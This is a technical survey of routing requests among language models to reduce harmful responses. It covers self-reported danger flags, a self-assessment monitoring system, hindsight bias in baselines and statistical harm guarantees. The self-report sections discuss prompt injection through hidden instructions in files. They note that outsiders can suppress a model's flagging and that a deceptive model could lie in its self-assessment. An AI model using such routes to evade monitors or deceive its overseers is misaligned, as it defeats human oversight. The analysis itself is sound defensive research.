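A live router can't get this number without a lot of computation, because it would need 43 other models to answer the request and a judge to mark every answer. It would then have little use for a prediction, because it could return one of the responses that the judge had passed. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore present the figure as a diagnostic and say it isn't a ceiling on what a router could achieve.

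A small panel of trial models might give a router some of the benefit of knowing which requests are hard. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 10% chance of harm from any model, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. Suppose also that the models fail independently within each group. A router that knew which requests were hard would predict harm with an AUROC of 0.77. Without that knowledge, it would reach 0.64 using the result from one trial model and 0.73 using the results from three. This example is invented, but a service could run the same calculation on HELM's published results before paying for a panel.

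The service can use the panel's number, like difficulty predicted from text, to decide when to take more care, for example by using its most cautious model. But it can't use the number to identify which model has a particular strength on that request.

### Believing a report or learning its reliability

A model's report on its own safety is the cheapest probe of all, and there are two ways to use it. The router can believe it, by treating "safe" as safe. Or it can enter the report as one more feature and learn from judged outcomes how much weight it deserves:

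p_i(x, r) = σ(v_i · z(x) + w_i r + c_i)

This is the basic text router's formula with one term added. Here *r* is 1 if model *i* reports danger and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the weight training gives to that report. If the reports carry no information, w_i will be close to zero.

Each model needs its own weight, because recognising danger and avoiding it are separate abilities. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports that models often answer questions they have correctly identified as harmful, in up to 30% of cases for Claude 3.7 and over 50% for Mistral Large. Newer models may do better. The invented figures below show why the difference matters.

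| Chance of a harmful response | Model calls the request dangerous | Model calls the request safe |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% |
| Model B | 40% | 5% |

When both models flag a request as dangerous, a router that relies only on their reports can't choose between them. A router that has learned from outcomes sends the request to A, which usually refuses requests it flags as dangerous. When both models rate a request as safe, the router that has learned from outcomes sends it to B.

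A router needs harmful examples to learn how much weight to give a model's self-reports, and the safest model on HELM has only 13. If its reports had caught ten of them, the best estimate of the share they catch would be 77%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from 46% to 95%. The weight can also become wrong when the model changes or when users start sending different requests. If the judge that supplied the outcomes misses the same harms as the model, the reports will look more reliable than they are.

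### Anthropic's self-assessment

The best case for self-reports comes from a system that Anthropic uses on its own traffic, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether it involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason.

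On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods missed.

The method needs little extra computation because the system has just processed the whole conversation and still holds the results in memory. It only has to read the new instruction and write a few tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives 23% for an earlier system of outside classifiers. The paper's own system needs much less than that, but partly because it reads the model's internal state.

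According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first trained Claude on model assessments by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that was given the full safety rules. It then used reinforcement learning to reward assessments that had the right format, category and priority. When the researchers left all examples of fraud out of this training, Claude still caught more than 80% of fraud cases. No text-based router has done as well on a held-out category, though Claude would have learned about fraud from the rest of its training.

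Ability matters a great deal. Among four sizes of model, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both with 1% false positives. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found a similar weakness in small open models that operate phones. Asking them to reflect on whether their output was harmful, and to refuse if so, barely increased refusals. Asking a model a plain question about whether a task was harmful, before it started, worked better. A router should therefore give little weight to reports from small models in its pool. A service that buys access to a closed model also can't train it to assess itself as Anthropic did.

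The 78% is also a rate of agreement with another classifier, not a rate of correct answers. Claude learned from a stronger model, so it will tend to miss what that model misses, and a test against a similar classifier may not reveal those gaps.

As with SCRouter's probe, most flags will be false alarms if harmful conversations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, only about one flag in 14 would be correct. This is acceptable for deciding what a person should review first, but it makes raw flag rates a poor way to compare models:

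| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Share of conversations flagged | 1.15% | 1.18% |

In this invented example, both models catch 78% of harmful conversations. A has twice as many harmful conversations as B, but B gets more flags because its false alarm rate is slightly higher. The flag also concerns the request, so a flagged conversation isn't a failure if the model refused. To count a model's failures, the service should look for conversations that the model flagged but did not refuse, then have a separate judge check a sample.

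The assessment comes after the response, so it can't help with the first choice of model. A service could hold back the response until the assessment is ready and switch to a fallback if necessary, but it couldn't then show the answer word by word as the model writes it. Anthropic uses the assessments for monitoring instead. 凤凰网 reports that using them to block responses immediately would lower attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows attackers which wording to change. A visible switch to another model could give them the same clue.

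### When no flag appears

There is a case against relying on self-reports, although one result seems to favour them. Bhatti and Vaddina studied AI agents that read files containing hidden malicious instructions. Harm followed in only 0.4% of episodes in which the agent remarked on the suspicious content, compared with 63% of those in which it didn't. A service might conclude that it could trust any agent that flags such content and replace any that doesn't.

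Part of this gap may come from how it was measured. A single call to a judge model decided both whether the agent had flagged the content and whether the attack had succeeded. A flag may make the judge less likely to record a success, and the marking instructions may also have linked the two judgments.

Differences between models could also produce much of the gap. In this data, two models never flag anything, and a third flags 2 of 420 episodes. If one model always flagged and resisted attacks, while another never flagged them and usually failed, the flag would predict harm very well across the two models. But the router already knows which model it is using, so the flag would add no information. To find out whether the flag is useful, a service has to compare flagged and unflagged episodes from the same model, ideally under the same attack.

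Silence is therefore hard to interpret. If a model usually reports attacks, its silence may be reassuring, or it may mean that the model missed one. Silence from a model that never reports attacks is uninformative. A router that relied on self-reports would favour the silent models, because they would appear never to face any danger.

Bhatti and Vaddina also found that outsiders can lower how often a model flags malicious content. A weight learned from past episodes does not protect against this, because it works only if the model's reports stay as reliable as they were in training. 凤凰网 raises a related worry that a future model that had learned to deceive users could also lie in its self-assessment.

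### Whether several reports fail together

A service could try to catch these errors by asking several models. If three models each miss 22% of harmful cases, the figure for Fable 5, and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case about 1% of the time.

The models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because language models often make the same mistakes. Suppose every model misses the same 10% of harmful cases, for instance because the harm is spread over several innocent-looking steps. Each model must then miss about 13% of the remaining cases for its overall miss rate to stay at 22%.

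| Models reporting | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 10.2% |

When the models share a blind spot, the second model still removes nearly half of the misses, but the third removes few more. False alarms add up across models as they do across judges, so three models with false-alarm rates of 1% each can have a combined rate of up to 3%.

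The sources on self-assessment and recognition don't report how often several models' self-reports miss the same harm, so the size of this shared blind spot is unknown. There is some reason to expect a large one, because models that learned to assess themselves from the same teacher will share its gaps, and this could easily apply to every model from one company. Asking a single model fifty follow-up questions has the same limitation, because every reply depends on what that model can recognise.

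A service can measure the blind spot the same way as the co-failure ceiling, by running harmful test cases through every model and counting those that no model reports. No model should see another's verdict before giving its own. The test set should also include cases that people found, because one built only from the models' own flags would leave out the harm that all of them miss.

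## Whether a router beats the best fixed model

A router is only worth running if it does better than the best fixed model. Many published comparisons use a tougher baseline, the hindsight-best model, which the evaluator picks using the test results. In Li and colleagues' accuracy benchmark, for example, the "Best Single" model is the one with the highest average accuracy "in hindsight".

Whether a router does better can depend on which model it is compared with. On HELM Safety, Bhatti and Vaddina found that a router did clearly worse than the hindsight-best model but slightly better than the best fixed model on the same requests.

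### Why hindsight favours the fixed model

Let ĥ_j be the share of test requests on which model *j* responds harmfully, and let *b* be the best fixed model, which the service chose on its training data. The advantage of choosing with hindsight is:

C = ĥ_b − min_j ĥ_j ≥ 0

*C* can't be negative, because *b* belongs to the pool and the second term is the lowest rate in the pool. Choosing the fixed model in hindsight can therefore make it look better but never worse. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) proved in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that accuracy has a bias in the same direction, since the highest score on a random sample of questions will on average be at least as high as the best model's true accuracy when every model is measured on that sample.

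Part of *C* is due to luck. Suppose every model in a pool responds harmfully to 10% of requests, independently of the others, and a test has 100 requests. The lower of two models' measured harm rates will average 8.3%, and the lowest of 44 will average about 4%, even though all the models are equally safe. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) traces the discovery of this bias to a 1971 paper on auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

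The rest of *C* is a real difference in safety. If the requests have changed, another model may be safer on the new ones, but the service is still using its old choice. Bhatti and Vaddina call this part regret and the lucky part optimism. On average, *C* is the sum of the two, and each has a limit:

optimism ≤ √(ln k / 2n)

regret ≤ √(ln k / 2m) + 2Δ

Here *k* is the number of models, *n* the number of test requests and *m* the number of training requests. Δ is the largest change in any model's true harm rate between the two kinds of request. More data shrinks the square roots but not Δ, so a service can't protect itself against new kinds of request by running more tests on old ones. The limits are loose. With two models and 79 test requests, optimism alone could reach 6.6 percentage points, so researchers have to measure *C* to know whether it matters.

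### The comparison on HELM Safety

Bhatti and Vaddina used the same 393 HELM requests, 44 models and five sets of held-out categories as in their tests of text features, and again counted a flag from either judge as harm. They ran the comparison on the full pool of 44 models and on smaller random pools of two, three and five models, with 200 pools of each size. The router predicted harm from the words of the request, and they tuned it only on training data.

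| Models in pool | Hindsight-best model | Best fixed model | Router | Router minus best fixed model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.73% | 22.99% | 22.28% | −0.71 |
| 3 | 12.78% | 19.51% | 18.13% | −1.38 |
| 5 | 6.54% | 16.22% | 13.86% | −2.36 |
| 44 | 0.00% | 11.27% | 8.19% | −3.08 |

The hindsight-best rates are lower than the ones given earlier for these requests because here the researchers picked the hindsight-best model separately for each of the five test sets. With all 44 models available, each set had at least one model that produced no harmful responses, so no router could beat the hindsight-best model.

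The router adds between 3.6 and 8.2 points of harm compared with the model that was best in hindsight, but removes between 0.7 and 3.1 points compared with a model that the service could actually have chosen.

Those are averages, but the median difference between the router and the best fixed model is zero at every pool size, so a typical service would have gained nothing. In a second run of 750 comparisons on two-model pools, the router had a lower harm rate than the best fixed model in 6.9% of comparisons and the same rate in 91.7%. Even the average gain with two models is less than a tenth of the 8 points of headroom.

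Testing the models on more categories before choosing one might prevent more harm than adding a router. One of the 44 models responds harmfully to only 3.3% of all the requests, but a service that chose its model using four of the five sets of categories had an average harm rate of 11.3% on the fifth.

### When new requests resemble old ones

Routing works much better when the test requests come from familiar categories. When Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison with the 393 requests split at random, the hindsight-best model's advantage over the best fixed model fell to 0.3 points with two models and 3.0 with all 44. The router beat the hindsight-best model at every pool size, by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average. With two models, its harm rate was 2.4 points below the hindsight-best model's, and so about 2.7 points below the best fixed model's.

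The router could do this because it recognised the categories, and different models were safest on different ones. A single model can't match that, even one chosen with hindsight. In the random-split test, the tuned router used more than one model in 59% to 100% of pools, depending on pool size.

The two-model results also show why a fixed choice is riskier when the categories are new:

| | Familiar categories | Held-out categories |
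|---|---|---|
| Pools where the model chosen in training was not the safer one in the test | 6% | 21% |
| Average extra harm in those pools (points) | 4 | 20 |

With new categories, the service was more likely to have the wrong model, and the mistake cost more.

A service with stable traffic therefore has a good case for routing, though the gain will look small across all its traffic. If one request in 1,000 resembles the HELM requests, lowering the rate of harmful responses to those by 2.7 percentage points prevents 27 harmful responses per million requests.

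### Why the tuned router stops routing

In the held-out test, the tuned router usually sent every request to one model. This follows from a setting, λ, which controls how much a prediction about an individual request can affect the choice. The router gives each model *i* a score and picks the model with the lowest:

s_i(x) = λp_i(x) + (1 − λ)p̄_i

Here p_i(x) is the text router's predicted chance of harm, as before, and p̄_i is the average of its predictions for model i over all requests. At λ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary text router. Lower values shrink each prediction toward the model's average. At λ = 0, only the average is left, so the router chooses the same model for every request.

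Suppose model A's average predicted harm is 12% and model B's is 10%. For one request, the predictions are 6% for A and 15% for B. At λ = 1, the router picks A. At λ = 0.1, A scores 11.4% and B scores 10.5%, so the router picks B. With these averages, the router picks A only if A's predicted harm on the request is more than 2(1 − λ)/λ percentage points below B's, which is 2 points at λ = 0.5 and 18 points at λ = 0.1.

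Bhatti and Vaddina chose λ by trying different values on the training data. For pools of three, five and 44 models, the best value was zero on all five test sets. For pools of two, it was zero on four sets and 0.2 on the other. The tuned router used more than one model within a test set in only 0.5% of two-model pools, and never in larger pools. When they let λ differ between pools, the router occasionally switched models and caused slightly less harm.

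The router's average gain therefore came almost entirely from choosing a different single model, which accounts for 98.2% of the gain in two-model pools and all of it in larger ones. The best fixed model is the one with the lowest *measured* harm in training, while a router with λ at zero picks the one with the lowest average *predicted* harm. These are usually the same model. With all 44 models, the two methods chose the same model for three of the five test sets, so the 3.1-point gain depends on two choices and is weak evidence for either method.

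One of Bhatti and Vaddina's controls suggests why tuning favours a low λ. They shuffled each model's predictions among the requests, which removes any information about individual requests but keeps each model's average. With 44 models and λ at 1, the router's harm rate was 5.1 points above the hindsight-best model's when it used the real predictions, and 1.1 points above when it used the shuffled ones. The router probably did better without information about individual requests because its prediction errors on a new category tend to go the same way. For example, it might underestimate one model's risk on every request in that category.

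Collapsing onto one model makes sense when that model is a good choice, but a router can also collapse onto a poor one. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), trained routers almost always picked the smallest model, whichever features the researchers gave them. That model was the correct label for about 79% of the test requests. The router scored about 8 points below a perfect selector on general instructions and about 44 points below on medical questions. A safety router could fail similarly if most of its training requests are harmless and those requests are all labelled with the cheapest model.

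### What each moved request is worth

A router can change the harm rate only on requests that it moves away from the fixed model. Bhatti and Vaddina express this as an identity:

change in harm rate = share of requests moved × average harm added per move

Suppose the fixed model responds harmfully to 50 of 1,000 requests, and the router moves 100 of the 1,000 to other models. The fixed model would have responded harmfully to 20 of those 100, and the other models respond harmfully to 15. The average harm added per move is −5 percentage points, so the overall harm rate changes by 10% × −5 = −0.5 points, from 5.0% to 4.5%.

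In the HELM test with 44 models, the tuned router moved every request in two of the five test sets and none in the other three. The moves lowered the harm rate by 7.7 points in those two sets, which works out to the table's 3.1-point reduction across all five (40% × 7.7).

An average can hide harm that the router causes. In the invented example, the router might have prevented 12 harmful responses and caused seven new ones. Shihab and colleagues separate the same two effects, but they measure wrong answers rather than harmful ones. In a small test on school mathematics, they used a selector that always took the answer of the most confident model. It corrected the best fixed model's answer on 10% of questions but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 13%, so its accuracy was three percentage points lower.

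Shrinkage helps mainly by reducing how many requests the router moves away from the fixed model. With all 44 HELM models, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 cut the share of requests moved from 58.8% to 0.3%. This prevents most of the bad moves, but also most of the good ones.

### How accurate the predictions would have to be

Bhatti and Vaddina also generated artificial predictions with a chosen AUROC to find how accurate a router must be to match a baseline. The required accuracy depends on the baseline and on whether the router shrinks its predictions.

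| Models in pool | No shrinkage, against hindsight-best model | No shrinkage, against best fixed model | With shrinkage, against best fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8976 | 0.7857 | 0.6313 |
| 3 | 0.9197 | 0.7678 | 0.6379 |
| 5 | 0.9305 | 0.7389 | 0.6305 |
| 44 | Impossible | 0.6842 | 0.6165 |

The best text features in Bhatti and Vaddina's tests, from the largest encoder, scored 0.6901 on held-out categories. That is well below the 0.7857 a router needs to beat the best fixed model with two models and no shrinkage, and barely above the 0.6842 it needs with 44. They didn't run a router on that encoder, so passing the lower threshold doesn't show that a router using it would beat the best fixed model.

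With shrinkage, the word-based features also pass the threshold, at 0.6509. This fits the small average gains in the HELM test, but passing doesn't mean that the router is usefully choosing between models. As that test showed, a tuned router can beat the best fixed model by settling on a different fixed model.

Two routers with the same AUROC can also perform very differently. In a simulation with three models and an AUROC of 0.80, Bhatti and Vaddina changed only how widely the scores were spread for harmful cases relative to harmless ones. The router went from 1.0 point better than the hindsight-best model to 5.5 points worse. When the scores for harmful cases are widely spread, some are very low, and the router picks the model with the lowest score. AUROC doesn't show this because it weights every comparison between a harmful case and a harmless one equally.

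Moves also added the most harm on the hardest requests. In pools of three models, a move added 0.7 points of harm on requests that fewer than 15% of models failed, and 33 points on requests that 50% to 70% failed. A service should therefore test its router separately on hard requests.

### How widely the result holds

Hindsight has a large advantage on only one of seven safety test sets. The table shows the size of this advantage for pools of two models and compares it with headroom when the categories are new.

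| Test set | Familiar groups (points) | Held-out groups (points) | Share of headroom, held-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests in HELM | 0.26 | 4.54 | 57% |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.36 | 0.76 | 40% |
| SimpleSafetyTests in HELM | 0.74 | 0.64 | 60% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 12% |
| XSTest in HELM | 0.22 | 0.44 | 52% |
| HarmBench, original data | 0.06 | 0.19 | 3% |
| XSTest, human labels | 0.05 | 0.03 | 17% |

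Bhatti and Vaddina decided in advance that the 95% interval for the difference between familiar and held-out groups had to lie entirely above zero. Three of the seven sets met this standard: the HELM version of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench. They had also predicted an advantage of at least 2 points on AIR-Bench but found about half a point. The sets aren't independent, since several share models or requests. New categories can make hindsight more valuable, but nobody can yet predict by how much.

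The percentages in the last column can mislead when the headroom is tiny. On SimpleSafetyTests, hindsight accounts for 60% of the headroom, but the headroom is only about one percentage point.

Even on HELM, the difference between the held-out and familiar results depends heavily on one category. It falls from 4.1 points to 1.1 without copyright, which supplies 100 of the 393 requests. The two-model advantage also depends on how the categories are grouped. When Bhatti and Vaddina randomly assigned the categories to the five test sets 200 times, the advantage averaged 3.7 points and mostly fell between 2.6 and 4.5, so their original grouping gave one of the higher values.

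The router's gain depends on the judge mostly in the largest pool, as does the advantage of hindsight. With all 44 models, the 3.1-point gain over the best fixed model falls to 1.0 point if only the Llama judge's flags count, and to zero if only the GPT judge's do. With two models, the gain is between 0.6 and 0.9 points however harm is counted.

Bhatti and Vaddina checked the accuracy benchmark from Li and colleagues and found that choosing the Best Single model in hindsight made no difference with the full pool of 20 models, even when whole data sets were held out. One model did well enough across the data sets to be picked with or without hindsight. The comparison in that benchmark is therefore fair, but choosing in hindsight would be misleading on HELM.

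### How much of the gap is task type

Studies of accuracy also find that routers capture only a small part of the possible gain. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four sets of questions and chose the best fixed model for each set without using the test answers. The strongest router beat that model by 1.4 to 2.6 points, which was 7.5% to 14.4% of what a perfect selector would gain. After allowing for the number of methods they compared, they couldn't rule out that the true gain was zero.

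These percentages may be slightly unfair to routers, because a perfect selector also benefits from luck when models answer with some randomness. In one pool of three models in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best single model answered 96.1% of problems correctly. The perfect selector's score varied from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending only on which answer from each model the researchers kept.

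*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found the same convergence among routers that Li and colleagues did. On one of its five benchmarks, the top 15 of its 21 methods scored within 0.23 points of each other. The paper attributes this to routers learning mostly which models are strong overall, and little about which will succeed on a particular request. This fits the collapse on HELM, where the router relied on each model's average and mostly ignored the request.

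In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) asked what kind of information would close the gap. Lee tested 14 recent models on 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran the whole test twice with identical settings and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times.

| Method of choosing | Correct answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
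| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| One model for each task type | 266 |
| One model for each combination of task type and language | 268 |
| Perfect selector | 274 |

The perfect selector got 29 more answers right than the best single model. A fixed list with one model per task type gained 21 of those, and choosing by language as well gained two more, which left only six for a router that looks at individual questions. The list Lee finally adopted gave up a few correct answers to save money. It scored 262 and cost $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for Claude Opus 5.

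Lee's repeated run also shows how uncertain the choice of a best fixed model can be. With the same settings, 5.4% of the marks changed between the two runs. Claude Opus 5 beat Gemini 3.7 Flash by a single question, and five different models came first across ten reasonable scoring methods. When the leading models are this close, picking the wrong one lowers the score only slightly on similar questions. It could lower the score much more on a new kind of question, as it did on HELM.

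The figure of 21 answers is probably an overestimate. Lee used the same 294 questions to choose the models for the list and to score it. The list required seven choices, each based on 42 questions, so it had more chances to benefit from luck than the best single model, which Lee chose once using all 294. The questions for each task type also came from a single source, so the list may reflect quirks of those sources as well as differences between tasks.

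The questions tested accuracy, but a similar list might work for safety, since the HELM router also succeeded mainly by recognising categories. A service could list the safest model for each familiar category that its router can identify reliably, and use the best fixed model for everything else. It should choose the list and the fixed model on one set of requests, then compare them on another. It should then repeat the comparison with whole categories held out, to measure how much the list protects against new kinds of misuse.

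## What statistical guarantees a router can carry

Before switching on a router, a service may want to guarantee a limit on harm, for example that at most 1% of the requests sent to a certain model will get a harmful response. It can do this without access to the model's workings, using a standard statistical formula and a *calibration set*, a sample of requests with judged responses. The guarantee holds only if future requests resemble that sample.

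### From test results to an upper bound

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a predictor of harm, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect a calibration set of requests that were not used in training, and have a judge mark the model's response to each.
3. Choose a threshold on the predicted risk. The model answers requests below the threshold, and a fallback model takes the rest.
4. Count the calibration requests below the threshold (*n*) and the harmful responses among them (*k*). Calculate an upper bound on the true harm rate for such requests, and use the threshold only if the bound is no higher than the target, α.

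Most of the methods use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the harm rate *p* at which the model would do as well as it did, or better, with a probability of only δ:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

If δ is 5%, the service can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the bound. With no failures, the formula reduces to:

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If a model handles 300 requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.99%. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would do this only about 5% of the time. With three failures in 300 requests, the measured rate is 1%, but the upper bound is 2.6%.

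The bound for requests that qualify for the model holds even if the predictor is poor, though fewer requests will then qualify. The bound does depend on the judge, since harm that the judge misses doesn't count as a failure.

A service that relies on the measured error rate without the bound takes a considerable risk. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) set limits on a router's error rate and on the share of requests it declines to answer. They chose the cheapest router that met both limits on one sample, then tested it on new requests. It broke at least one limit in 32% of deployments. Requiring routers to pass a formal statistical test cut this to 0.12%, but a router qualified in only 78% of cases, compared with 92% without the test. The limits allowed error rates of 30% to 70%, which is very loose by safety standards.

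### Rare and severe harms

The number of cases needed grows quickly as the target falls. These figures are for 95% confidence:

| Target harm rate | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Only requests below the threshold count towards these numbers, so if half of all requests qualify, the service needs about 5,990 judged responses to certify a harmful response rate of 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests a day could meet that target and still give 1,000 harmful responses a day.

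The bound also counts every failure equally, whether it is an insult or instructions for making a nerve agent. A service can calculate a separate bound for severe harms, but it would want a target of 0.01% or lower for them.

Concentrating the testing on dangerous requests is more efficient. If no more than one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model responds harmfully to at most 1% of those, the overall harm rate from dangerous requests is at most one in 100,000. Establishing the 1% limit takes only 299 dangerous test requests without a failure. However, the test requests have to be typical of the dangerous requests users send, which is difficult to check.

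The predictor may also be too weak to reach a strict target. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, derive the condition it must meet. If *h* is the model's harm rate before any selection, there must be a threshold at which:

share of harmless cases accepted / share of harmful cases accepted ≥ h(1 − α) / ((1 − h)α)

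To cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the router must accept harmless cases at about ten times the rate of harmful ones. The best text features in Bhatti and Vaddina's tests had an AUROC of 0.69 on held-out categories. If the scores for harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, a router using a predictor with that AUROC can reach the tenfold ratio only by accepting about 0.4% of requests and sending the rest to the fallback model.

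### Searching for a threshold

A service will usually try many thresholds, and each one it tries is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, certifying 0.1% requires 5,989 clean cases instead of 2,995.

The same problem arises when choosing a model. The safest of HELM's 44 models gave 13 harmful responses to 393 requests, so the 95% upper bound on its harmful response rate is 5.2%. But anyone who picked this model because it had the fewest failures has in effect run 44 tests. Dividing δ by 44 to correct for this raises the bound to about 7%.

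*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ. The service sets the order of the thresholds in advance, tests a strict one first, then tests looser ones until one fails, and uses the last that passed. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, points out that the first threshold must let through enough cases to be certifiable, or the search ends immediately. Balaji tested this method on small models solving school mathematics problems, with a target error rate of three-quarters of each model's usual rate. It certified a threshold in 28% of trials, compared with 10% for a method that divides δ. *I-CALM* (2026) runs similar searches from several starting points, and its system answers nothing if no threshold passes.

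Uddin and colleagues search in the opposite direction, starting with the loosest threshold and tightening it until one passes. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but their search continues past thresholds that fail, so it has many chances to accept an unsafe one. Their argument therefore doesn't establish the stated confidence level. Balaji notes that a similar shortcut, which uses the calibration data to choose the starting point, has no proof of validity.

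### What the 2026 methods promise

The four recent methods below apply these ideas to routing. They are often called *conformal*, which means that they use a calibration set to provide a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of the data. None of the four was tested on harmful responses, although some of the papers have "safety" in their titles.

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), a student workshop paper, routes requests between the cheap model Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4. Its predictor uses only the request as input. The paper defines using Mixtral as unsafe when Mixtral would be wrong and GPT-4 would be right. If both would be wrong, using Mixtral counts as safe, because GPT-4 would not have helped. That definition makes sense for saving money but not for preventing harm, because a harmful response from Mixtral would count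 as safe whenever GPT-4's response was also harmful.

On school mathematics, with a failure limit of 30%, their router sent 37% of questions to the cheap model, which failed on 28.0% of them. With a threshold tuned without the bound, the router sent 60% to the cheap model, but the failure rate was 31.7%, above the limit. On general knowledge questions, with a limit of 20%, the bounded router sent 90% to the cheap model, which failed on 19.1% of them. These results come from a single split of the data.

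Uddin and colleagues apply the same approach to tables of numbers, to decide when a simple decision tree that people can inspect may replace a large, opaque statistical model. The tree counts as safe if its extra prediction error stays within a tolerance. With the most generous tolerance and a 20% limit, the tree handled 66% of cases, and its average failure rate was 12%.

They also tested a method that predicts the size of the extra error and puts a margin around the prediction. That margin is valid on average over all cases, but the router picks the cases with low predicted error, and many of those predictions are too low. At a limit of 20%, this method exceeded the limit in 56% of the settings where it used the tree at all, compared with 12% for the Clopper-Pearson method. A service that routes on predicted harm should likewise measure failures among the requests it routes.

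Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, choose a set of models for each request and combine their answers, for example by majority vote. They limit the average chance that the set contains no model with a correct answer, using a simpler rule:

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

By this rule, 999 cases without a failure are enough for a target failure rate of 0.1%, compared with 2,995 for Clopper-Pearson at 95% confidence. But the guarantee is weaker, because it holds only on average over the calibration sets the service might have drawn. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2% would have no failures in 999 cases about 14% of the time.

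RACER can also abstain, by adding an imaginary "null" model that counts as correct when every real model is wrong. But the system still answers when the set contains both the null model and real ones. If all the real models are wrong, the user then gets a wrong answer, yet the request counts as a success under the guarantee. The bound therefore doesn't limit how often users see a wrong answer.

*CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) counts a request as a failure when every model called gets it wrong, and it takes account of which models fail on the same requests. Suppose model A fails on 20 of 100 requests. Model B fails on 22, including 18 of the 20 that A fails on. Model C fails on 40, including only five of A's 20. Although B is more accurate than C, calling A and B leaves 18 requests without a correct answer, while calling A and C leaves five. CopRoute therefore orders models by how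 many of the remaining failures each one fixes, then calibrates how many models to call, starting from the top of the list.

At a 5% limit, CopRoute needed the fewest calls on nine of ten data sets. This gain comes from the order in which it calls the models. A further adjustment for dependence between models, which changes when the router stops calling them, brought no consistent benefit. The guarantee doesn't rely on either the ordering or the adjustment being right, because the final calibration counts joint failures directly. The guaranteed limit can't be lower than the pool's co-failure rate, β.

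| Method | What counts as a failure | Kind of promise | If nothing qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and Bauer | Cheap model wrong, GPT-4 right | 90% confidence | GPT-4 answers everything |
| Uddin and colleagues | Decision tree's extra error exceeds the tolerance | 90% confidence, if the search is valid | The larger model handles everything |
| Hao and colleagues | Set misses every correct model, or omits the null model when all are wrong | On average | The system abstains on that request |
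| Kasa and colleagues | Every model called is wrong | On average | No router is approved |

The last two methods guarantee something about a set of models, but the user sees only one answer. In a test on general knowledge questions with a 10% limit, CopRoute's final answers were 81.0% correct and cost $1.90 per 1,000 questions, while the best single model was 81.4% correct and cost $1.43. For harm, a set that contains one harmless response helps only if a judge can pick it out, and the guarantee does not cover the judge's mistakes.

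A service can get a guarantee about the responses users receive by treating the complete router as one fixed system. It runs the router on the calibration set, counts the harmful responses the router returns, and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound once. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that this method gives a valid bound for a two-stage system if the thresholds are fixed in advance.

### When no model qualifies

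Sending every uncertified request to a fallback model is safe only if the fallback is safe. If 40% of requests go to a model with a harm rate of at most 1%, and the other 60% go to a fallback with a harm rate of 3%, the overall rate can be as high as 2.2%. The fallback therefore needs its own bound on harm. Refusing those requests would avoid the harm, but 60% of requests would go unanswered.

The service can also keep its best fixed model until there is good evidence that a router does better. *PaSM* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models made by blending the weights of two others. It uses a router only if the 95% lower bound on the router's gain over the best fixed blend is above zero. The safety score counts both harmful answers and needless refusals. Four routers that had scored more than five points below the fixed blend matched it under this rule, mostly because the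 rule rejected them in favor of the blend. The routers use a model's internal state, but the rule needs only test results.

Certificates that are rarely issued deserve particular suspicion. A confidence level of 90% means that at most 10% of all attempts end in a false certificate, and attempts that end without one count as successes. Balaji shows that this limits the error rate among issued certificates only to:

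P(certificate is wrong | issued) ≤ δ / P(issued)

If δ is 10% and only 10% of attempts produce a certificate, all of those certificates could be wrong. In one of Balaji's simulations, the method issued a certificate in 0.4% of attempts, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, although most of the wrong ones missed the target only narrowly.

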